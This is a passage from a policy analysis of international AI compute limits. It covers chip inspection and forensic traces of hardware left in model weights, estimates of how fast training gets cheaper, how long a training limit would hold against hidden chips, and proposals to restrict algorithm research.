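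Random sampling makes this cheaper than it sounds. If a developer uses a share *f* of its chips for forbidden work and inspectors check *n* chips, the chance that they pick at least one of the guilty chips is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were used in violation of the rules, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The method covers only declared chips, and it assumes that the owner cannot stop a chip from recording or make it record something false. Researchers have yet to develop protocols that are both secure and efficient enough.

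In Ansari's ratings of the main mechanisms, readiness falls as the evidence gets more detailed. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and took the more pessimistic view where sources disagreed.

| Mechanism | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of sites | Number and type of chips | Usable now |
| Power and heat monitoring | Approximate computing capacity | Usable now for rough detection |
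| Analysis of cloud records | Probable type of work | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Chip register | Owner and declared site | Near-term |
| Signal delay | Greatest possible distance from a server | Near-term as software |
| Operation counters resistant to tampering | Total FLOP | Needs research, no working prototype |
| Repeating samples of training | Whether a run matches its description | Needs research, no working prototype |
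| Approval of each run by several states | Consent to the run | Speculative |

Ansari argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors apply the same principle when they use easily broken seals that are hard to restore. This is reasonable for a declared data centre that inspectors visit regularly, but it doesn't help with a chip that has disappeared, because nobody will inspect it.

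Time is the main difficulty with on-chip mechanisms. Ansari relays an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If the companies had started at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2032 and 2034. Chips sold in the meantime would lack the mechanisms, and a thousandth of Nvidia's expected output for 2028 would be enough for a frontier training run. Governments would have to wait for the old chips to wear out, or register and watch them by other means.

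Until then, Barnett suggests, states that distrust the instruments could as a last resort switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Checking that a machine is off is much easier than checking what it computes. But the states would lose every useful service those chips provide, so this would suit an emergency better than a permanent agreement.

### Traces in published weights

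In November 2026 Will DePue, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI who heads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, offered a way to check chip use after the fact by examining the model itself. He reported that six recent Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, carry numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States had licensed no Blackwell chips for these companies, as far as anyone has reported.

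*DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, by Kasanmascheff, explains that the order in which a chip fills in a model's starting weights can reveal what kind of chip it is. Before training, a program generates random-looking numbers from a single starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. PyTorch, the software most developers use to build models, divides this work among parallel workers, whose number depends on how many processing units the chip has. In a simplified example with 48 workers, one worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81. Training changes nearly all of the weights, but a few keep their original values, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. Anyone who recovers the seed and the arrangement can tell what kind of chip produced them.

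An H100 has 132 of these processing units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement, then tested the best ones on weights he had left out of the search. With so many attempts, some combinations fit by luck, and he calculated that the best lucky fit would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The best fits for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above chance.

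DePue then repeated the process on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which an H100 could not do. The H100 did reproduce all 57,344 surviving starting values in DeepSeek's older V3, which the B300 could not, according to the Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer each time. AMD's MI300X can reproduce the Blackwell arrangement if its owner switches off some of its units, but small differences in arithmetic rule this out for V4-Flash, and DePue considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

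Outside checks have been limited so far. Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but DePue has not named them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. By mid-November, the public code included data for only five sets of weights, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Repeating them should be fairly easy, since the models are public and anyone can rent a Blackwell chip in the United States. Still, the exact matches on real hardware make the central claim for V4-Flash hard to dismiss.

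The claim is narrower than some headlines suggested, because a developer can create the starting weights on one machine and train on another. The evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", according to a passage quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. It does not show where the chips were or who owned them, and Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells abroad, at least until the rule of 16 November. American officials have alleged more. One told Reuters earlier in 2026 that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and would probably remove the technical traces before releasing its model, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

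The number of chips is much less certain than their type. One set of estimates is 4,500 Blackwells for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. These assume that the same kind of chip did all the training, and DePue's estimate for V4-Flash alone ranges from 250 to 4,500. The counts are presented as low-confidence estimates. If 4,500 is right for Kimi K3 and Moonshot rented the chips, a similar run would now use more than ten times the American limit on remote access.

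The traces are a poor basis for permanent monitoring. DePue found none in DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash, and developers who know about the method may avoid leaving any. An inspector with access to a company's unpublished weights could also use the method, but the traces only identify the kind of chip that created them, and enforcing a training limit requires knowing how many operations a run used.

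## How fast training gets cheaper

Registers, inspections and factory records limit how many chips a developer can gather unnoticed. The number it needs to train a model of a given capability falls every year, because chips and training methods both improve.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on an earlier Epoch AI figure of about 30% a year. The gains come from faster chips, not lower prices. In Epoch AI's comparison, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing.

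Algorithmic progress is the reduction in training compute that comes from better methods and, in part, from better training data. Cheaper chips let more people reach a training limit, but they don't change what it permits, because a run of 10^24 FLOP produces the same model whatever the chips cost. With better methods, the same run produces a more capable model. Better methods also help a violator that stockpiled chips before a ban, since it can use every newly published method on the chips it already has, while cheaper chips help it only if it can buy more.

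For a developer that spends the same amount each year, the two trends multiply. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write this as

effective compute after t years = starting compute × (h × a)^t

where h is the yearly gain from hardware and a is the yearly gain from algorithms and data. Effective compute is the amount of computing the old methods would have needed to get the same result. With h at 1.49 and a at 3, which is at the low end of the main estimates, effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. With a at 10, it grows about 15-fold. In both cases most of the growth comes from algorithms, which are also much the harder of the two to measure.

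### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest method is to fix a level of ability, find the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it, and see how quickly that minimum falls. If one model took F1 FLOP and an equally capable model released m months later took F2, then

yearly fall = (F1 ÷ F2)^(12 ÷ m)

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that matching AlexNet, the leading image-recognition model of 2012, took 44 times less training compute by 2019, a fall of about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured fall depends on the performance level chosen. Early models can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. But they might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard level, in which case better methods seem to account for nearly all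 the progress.

The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. As their measure of ability they used how badly each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They assumed that the error follows

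error = A ÷ (N × e^(n·t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(d·t))^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and t is time in years. The rates n and d measure how quickly better methods make each weight and each piece of text more effective, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the compute needed to reach a fixed error falls by a factor of e^(n+d) each year. In the preferred version of the model, that compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

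This figure covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. It also depends on assuming that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower, although he and two colleagues also estimated a rate of 3 times a year. Over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving, but Ho and colleagues found no saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

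### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Predicting text is only loosely connected to the abilities that worry governments. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into one capability score. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

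score = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of a developer's methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to the score. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score, e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 times.

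The least certain number is k, the factor by which training costs fall each year. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Including the statistical error in each case, the estimates range from 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates. Its author, Aaron Scher, who is also the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, went back to the simple method, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most falls by a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60.

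Part of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because Scher measured catch-up, which is how soon somebody can repeat an existing ability with less compute. To forecast the best models, people need to know how much the leaders' methods are improving, which requires guessing what old methods would have achieved with far more compute. Catch-up is usually faster, since followers know the ability is achievable and can train on the outputs of stronger models. Ho and Denain left out the models they could identify as having learned from stronger ones, while Scher kept them in.

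Scher also counted gains from post-training, which the 2024 study excluded. Many of the recent models he compared work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their scores but takes more inference. Users therefore bear some of the cost that appears to have been saved in training. Developers may also have trained newer models for particular tests, or test questions may have leaked into the training data. Either would make older models look worse by comparison.

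Finally, the simple method is very sensitive to individual models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. By the formula, the compute needed was falling by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, per year. The factors for Scher's own lines range from 2 to 30,000 per year. A commenter on the full post suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers were thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

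DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later somebody would match its index score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold drop, and the commenter predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold drop. The deadline has passed, but checking the forecasts requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, and Scher expected its mix of tests to change.

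| Estimate | Ability held fixed | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times (1.5 to 64 on later data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 tests | Leading models, without those known to have learned from stronger ones | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, main analysis | Score on an index of ten tests | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
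| MIRI, overall judgement | Existing abilities in general | Catching up, recent years and the next | 20 times (2 to 200) |

Anson Ho, who led the first two studies, has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses about 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says his guess might change from day to day. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use in post-training, so nobody has a reliable trend for that part. Like the studies in the table, Ho's guess is based on models released before 2026.

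Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares three: the 2024 study's halving every eight months, a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and 3 times a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). They nearly agree, but the last one measures what users pay to get a given test score from a finished model, not the cost of training. That price has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and the estimate of 3 removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

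The catch-up rate is usually the relevant one for designing controls, because a violator would normally be copying an ability that others already have. On present evidence, 3 times a year is too low an estimate of that rate, as both Scher and his critic thought. But if a treaty froze the frontier, a violator trying to go beyond it would have no stronger model to learn from, and Scher's figures would probably be too high.

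### What DeepSeek's V3 model showed

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside estimates are around 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which does better on standard tests, and reported training it with 2.788 million hours of H800 time. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, so assuming the chips ran at a third of peak speed, this comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. By these estimates, training compute fell by a factor of 6.4 in 21 months, or about 2.9 per year. Training V3 took about eight weeks on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, and training GPT-4 on the same chips would have taken nearly a year.

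Estimates of how fast training gets cheaper depend heavily on which models are compared. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released five months earlier. The Llama model took 30.84 million H100 hours to train and performed about the same as V3 or worse. GPU hours therefore fell by a factor of 11 in five months, equivalent to a factor of over 300 a year. A rate based on one pair of models reflects the older model's inefficiency as much as the speed at which methods are improving.

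Epoch AI regards V3 as an impressive but not very unusual instance of a long trend. V3 did show that a company outside the small group of American leaders could keep up with that trend and build a nearly leading model on about two thousand chips. Its main improvements also work at the largest scales, so American companies could use them too.

V3 is weaker evidence about export controls. Sanderson and colleagues conclude from it that controls cannot completely stop the targeted countries from building models nearly as good as the leading ones. But the H800 was a fast chip that could be legally sold in China until October 2023, so V3 shows little about what a country could do if it were short of fast chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but the chip bans. The reported hours also cover only the final training, not the research and failed experiments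 before it, and some people doubt the figure.

### Advances that only help with a lot of compute

If methods improved 10-fold a year, they would have improved about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Ho finds this hard to believe, since the two designs don't differ that much. He suggests that better data may explain a good deal of the progress. Developers once trained on more or less raw web pages, and they now spend billions of dollars on filtered, purpose-written and machine-generated material. If he is right, the restrictions on algorithm research proposed in MIRI's draft would miss an important source of progress unless they also covered data.

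Ho's other explanation is that some advances save more compute in larger training runs. Sanderson and colleagues call these advances compute-dependent, and those that help about equally at any scale compute-independent. Their main example of a compute-dependent advance is the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. It processes all the words in a text in parallel, which suits large clusters but adds overhead that outweighs the gains in small runs. They estimate that it cut the compute needed for translation tasks by a factor of 20 to 50. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, is compute-independent and cut compute by a factor of about 1.7.

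They also tested several advances on two versions of a small model, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. A gain above 1 means that the advance saved compute:

| Advance | Type | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings (a way of marking word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with a faster way of running the calculations | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
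| Multi-query attention (a memory-saving design) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each word is compared with fewer others) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent advances worked better in the larger model but still produced no savings there. The gains from the compute-independent advances shrank with size, which fits poorly with their name. The team had the resources to train only two tiny sizes and stopped long before the models had finished learning, so the experiment supports the distinction but provides little evidence about large models.

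*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, provides stronger evidence. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger run. Individual improvements to the transformer since 2017 saved much less, mostly under 2 times each, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from the LSTM to a modern transformer gives a predicted saving of 21.7 times, but the measured saving was 7.9 times.

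Extended to the size of typical 2023 models, these trends account for a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes make up 88% of the total. If this extrapolation is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from two old ones whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips.

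That conclusion depends on extrapolating from experiments of about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP to training runs of about 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the total gain at over 20,000 times for the same comparison, which it converts to about 2.2 times a year, so the size of the gain is still very uncertain. The study also leaves out post-training and most of the improvement in data.

### What the split means for controls

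The split helps denial regimes. If the largest gains go to developers with the most compute, a rival with fewer chips benefits less from the same published methods. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that past progress has favoured developers with more compute. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that modern methods let very small models match much larger ones, which gives some reason to doubt that a few chips will soon be enough.

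However, the small runs in these experiments are far smaller than anything a treaty would restrict, and MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a million times larger than the largest of them. Another compute-dependent advance, the mixture-of-experts design, uses only part of the model for each word, and Sanderson and colleagues think it helps most above about 10^23 FLOP. A violator working at MIRI's limit would therefore get most of the benefit of the compute-dependent advances found so far. A training limit could only withhold future advances that need still larger runs.

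A limit might also keep researchers from finding those advances. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Other ideas, such as training models to reason at length, would probably not have been worth trying on a model as small as GPT-2. Without large experiments, researchers couldn't tell which ideas work at that scale. But Sanderson and colleagues expect that researchers short of compute would turn to improvements that work at any scale, and that models would keep improving.

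It is uncertain how much models would improve if compute stopped growing. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues implies that better methods alone would add about 0.3 a year to the capability score, more than half the 0.55 a year by which the leading models have improved. But the researchers based the 0.3 estimate on years in which compute was growing quickly, and they assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress under a strict compute limit would be slower.

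AI systems that do research could speed up algorithmic progress further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that algorithmic work is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early, and that developers can use a better method immediately in their next training run. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably hold such systems back, because they too would need large runs to get the largest gains. He still gives about a 15% chance that methods will improve 100,000-fold in a single year.

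## How long a training limit lasts

A training limit fails once a violator's hidden chips can train a dangerous model on their own. If the compute needed to train such a model falls at a steady rate, three numbers are enough to estimate when the limit will fail: C, the FLOP needed today; g, the factor by which that requirement falls each year; and H, the FLOP the hidden chips can perform in a year.

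After t years a dangerous model needs C ÷ g^t, so the hidden chips can train it within a year once

C ÷ g^t = H

Rearranging gives g^t = C ÷ H, and taking logarithms gives the number of years the limit holds:

t = ln(C ÷ H) ÷ ln(g)

C ÷ H is the number of years the hidden chips would need with today's methods. The formula gives the number of yearly improvements it takes to cut that to one year.

### Worked cases

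Suppose C is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an illustrative figure close to the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025. With 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unregistered, running at half their peak speed, the violator can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. The run would take about 2,000 years with 2025 methods. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, then after 6.9 years the violator could complete the run in one year.

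| Hidden H100s | H (FLOP a year) | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 18.7 years | 6.9 years | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.5 years | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |

The values 3, 6 and 60 come from the main estimates of how fast training gets cheaper, and 1.5 is a guess at what a partly successful ban on research might achieve. If 100,000 H100s were hidden, the limit would already have failed, because those chips could finish the run in about four months.

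How long the limit lasts depends heavily on g. Errors in C or H matter less, because the formula takes their logarithm. If a dangerous model needs ten times as much compute as assumed, the limit lasts 2.1 years longer at g = 3 and about seven months longer at g = 60.

The dates in the table are for a violator that runs its chips for one year. If it is willing to run them for two, the limit fails 0.6 years earlier at g = 3. Training on 8-bit numbers, as MIRI assumes, doubles the speed of an H100 and has the same effect. The dates are when the violator could start its run, so the finished model would come up to a year later.

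The formula also ignores memory. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of it, enough to hold the weights of a leading open model, but training takes several times as much memory as the weights. The violator would have to train a smaller model or keep moving data to and from slower memory, so a very small cluster would probably need longer than the table shows.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about 1.8 years of progress at g = 3. Another jump of that size would make every date in the g = 3 column about 1.8 years earlier, and regulators might get little warning.

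Finally, the table assumes that the hidden stock never grows. If it grows by a factor h each year, the formula becomes

t = ln(C ÷ H) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(h))

If h is 1.49, matching the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, the limit at g = 3 lasts 5.1 years instead of 6.9 in the 16-chip case, and 2.3 years instead of 3.1 in the 1,000-chip case. Hidden compute that doubles every year shortens the limit as much as raising g from 3 to 6. Growth in hidden compute shortens the limit most when research is slow. At g = 1.5, a hidden stock that also grows 1.5-fold a year cuts the limit from 18.7 years to 9.4, so a limit would last only half as long if a government restricted research but neglected new chips.

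### How much compute a dangerous model needs

The table's value for C is a placeholder. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher, or a model with any other notable dangerous ability. Ansari relays a broader objection from Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail" because the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast.

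The human brain is one outside reference point. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) summarised his investigation for Open Philanthropy, in which he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. One of them adds up the signals that neurons send one another and gives about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. That is roughly the speed of one H100.

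Carlsmith's figure is for running a human-level system, while C is the compute needed to train one. A crude conversion treats a person's life as the training run. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second a thirty-year-old has used about 10^24 FLOP, which is also the level at which MIRI would ban training. With C at 10^24, 1,000 hidden H100s could do the run in about three weeks, and in the 16-chip case the limit lasts 1.3 years at g = 3.

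No known method learns as a person does, though, and people also start with brains that evolution has shaped. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that if the best balance between compute and data for current AI also applied to brains, a brain would need to learn from roughly 10,000 times as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. Multiplying the low estimate by 10,000 gives about 10^28 FLOP. At g = 3, sixteen hidden chips would then need 9.6 years of progress to catch up, compared with 1.3 for the low estimate. Scher and colleagues see the same gap as a warning that researchers could find much more efficient methods, since people learn from much less data than current models do.

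Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, puts the hardware requirement lower still. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound, and he considers 10^14 FLOP per second a "very conservative" one. An RTX 4090, a consumer gaming card, has a peak speed of about 8 × 10^13. A commenter objected that a graphics card reaches its peak speed only when it multiplies large matrices with few zeros, and that it would simulate the brain much less efficiently because few neurons are active at once.

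In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes discusses an old scenario in which a small team with very little hardware builds a system that improves itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or months. He thinks AGI will probably come from an undiscovered method that is closer to how the brain learns. If so, the size of today's training runs is a poor guide to C. C could drop by a factor of thousands in one step, and a limit that had looked safe for years would fail at once.

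A commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explanation of its limits goes further and thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 could do that in 27 hours. He concludes that nobody could practically enforce a limit that low, so a plan shouldn't depend on one, which seems right. If C is that low, chip controls fail whatever their design, so they are worth having only to the extent that C is probably much higher.

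Decent evidence suggests that C is higher for now. The most capable models have come from developers with very large clusters, and the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with the size of the training run. Researchers have been able to afford 10^23 FLOP for several years without building anything close to a human-level system. This suggests that a method needing so little compute is hard to find, though it doesn't rule one out. Byrnes discusses a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that put the requirement orders of magnitude above his own figure.

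C refers to a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reproducing that level starts to fall as soon as somebody reaches it. This is true even if frontier ability always needs frontier compute, as some people expect.

### Lowering the limit each year

Yudkowsky proposed that governments cap training compute and lower the cap over the years to compensate for better algorithms, with no exceptions for governments and militaries (*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, TIME, 2023). If the cap falls by the factor g each year, the most capable model anyone may train stays about the same.

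A training limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year would be about 4 × 10^21 after five years and 1.7 × 10^19 after ten, which is about nine hours of computing on one H100. University groups and hobbyists would reach that limit in ordinary projects.

The rule on cluster size would have to fall too. Under MIRI's assumptions, sixteen H100s need about two years to reach the amount of training compute it would initially ban. To keep unregistered owners two years away from a falling limit at g = 3, the state would have to require registration of single H100s after two and a half years. Single gaming cards would need registration after about five years, or after three if g is 6. Scher and colleagues suggest officials might lower the threshold from 16 chips to 8, which at g = 3 would offset less than eight months of progress.

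Officials would also need to know how fast to lower the limit. In MIRI's draft, they would learn this partly from the monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If models trained in that range kept getting better despite the ban on new methods, the technical body could infer that research was continuing somewhere and tighten the limits. But runs at declared facilities would not reveal a new method that a violator kept secret and used only on hidden chips.

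The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 set compute thresholds that trigger duties such as reporting, but training above them remains legal. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. A commenter on MIRI's post warned that officials who don't yet regard a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as frontier AI would resist banning it.

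A falling limit is still worth having, because most chips are in large data centres whose owners would probably comply. It keeps those owners from legally training a dangerous model. It doesn't affect hidden chips, so the dates in the table stay the same.

### Finding more of the hidden chips

If investigators cut H, the largest hidden cluster, from 1,000 H100s to 16, the limit lasts 3.8 years longer at g = 3 and one year longer at g = 60. But Scher and colleagues already expect such clusters to be hard to find, and training a given model takes fewer chips every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and, at g = 3, would take only about 1,000 two years later. A monitoring system therefore has to cover small clusters from the start or keep expanding to include them.

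In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that, as a cheap early step, governments could discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them towards renting. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres, leaving fewer places to search later.

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher option, which is to scrap all existing AI chips and close the factories that make them. A state that wanted to build superintelligence would then have to rebuild the industry first, which might take a decade or more and would be hard to hide. They decided against it because they think states can track chips and check their use well enough, and because scrapping the chips would also end the harmless uses of AI. If tracking and checking turned out to be inadequate, the case for scrapping the chips would be much stronger.

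### Restricting research

Lowering g would add the most time. With 1,000 hidden H100s, lowering it from 3 to 1.5 adds 5.4 years, compared with 3.8 from finding all but 16 of the chips. It is also the only one of these measures that could make a limit last for decades. The 20-year moratorium in *A Narrow Path* would need g to stay below about 1.46 if a violator had 16 hidden H100s, or 1.19 if it had 1,000. Even between 2012 and 2019, when far fewer people worked in AI, the yearly factor for image recognition was 1.7.

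MIRI's draft agreement would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train outside monitored facilities or to get around the FLOP limits;
- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research. States could not fund, host, teach or publish anything in the banned category. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The office could extend the rules to other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired ones, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. This is the draft's answer to a scenario like Byrnes's, though its authors admit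 that the agreement would not survive if a method that needed little compute succeeded.

Each country would have an agency that kept in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations and ran a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they were employed and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be evidence of illegal research.

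New methods need experiments, so compute limits could slow research by themselves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP of the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, or more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

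The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips from 2016. One H100 at full speed could repeat them in 11 hours. Nine of the innovations were faster ways of doing the same calculations, so the researchers needed only a negligible amount of arithmetic to check that they worked. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

None of the 36 used as much as 10^24 FLOP, even when all the experiments in a paper are added together, and 24 used less than 10^22. MIRI's training limit would therefore not have stopped any of them, and the approval process would have covered at most a third. The study also implies that American export controls are unlikely to slow China's research on algorithms much.

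The study probably understates the compute that researchers used, because it counts only published experiments. It leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But researchers short of compute would have used it more carefully. Barnett works at MIRI, and the result supports MIRI's view that limits on compute need a research ban alongside them, though the estimates for each paper are public, so others can check them.

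Tight limits may slow research more in the future. The FLOP used to develop an innovation, excluding the nine negligible cases, grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. But researchers under a limit would presumably look for innovations that small experiments can still find.

So the main restriction would have to fall on people, and the numbers are more encouraging there. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six leading models and got 2,708, ranging from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge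 computing budget to build a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, so watching the whole field would be a much bigger job.

Companies also produced 29 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study. A government can regulate a few dozen employers more easily than thousands of university departments, and most researchers want legal, well-paid work. If the ban ended funding, conferences and open publication for this research, only small secret teams would remain, and they couldn't easily build on one another's results. That could plausibly bring g well below 3, although nobody has measured how much progress depends on the size of the field.

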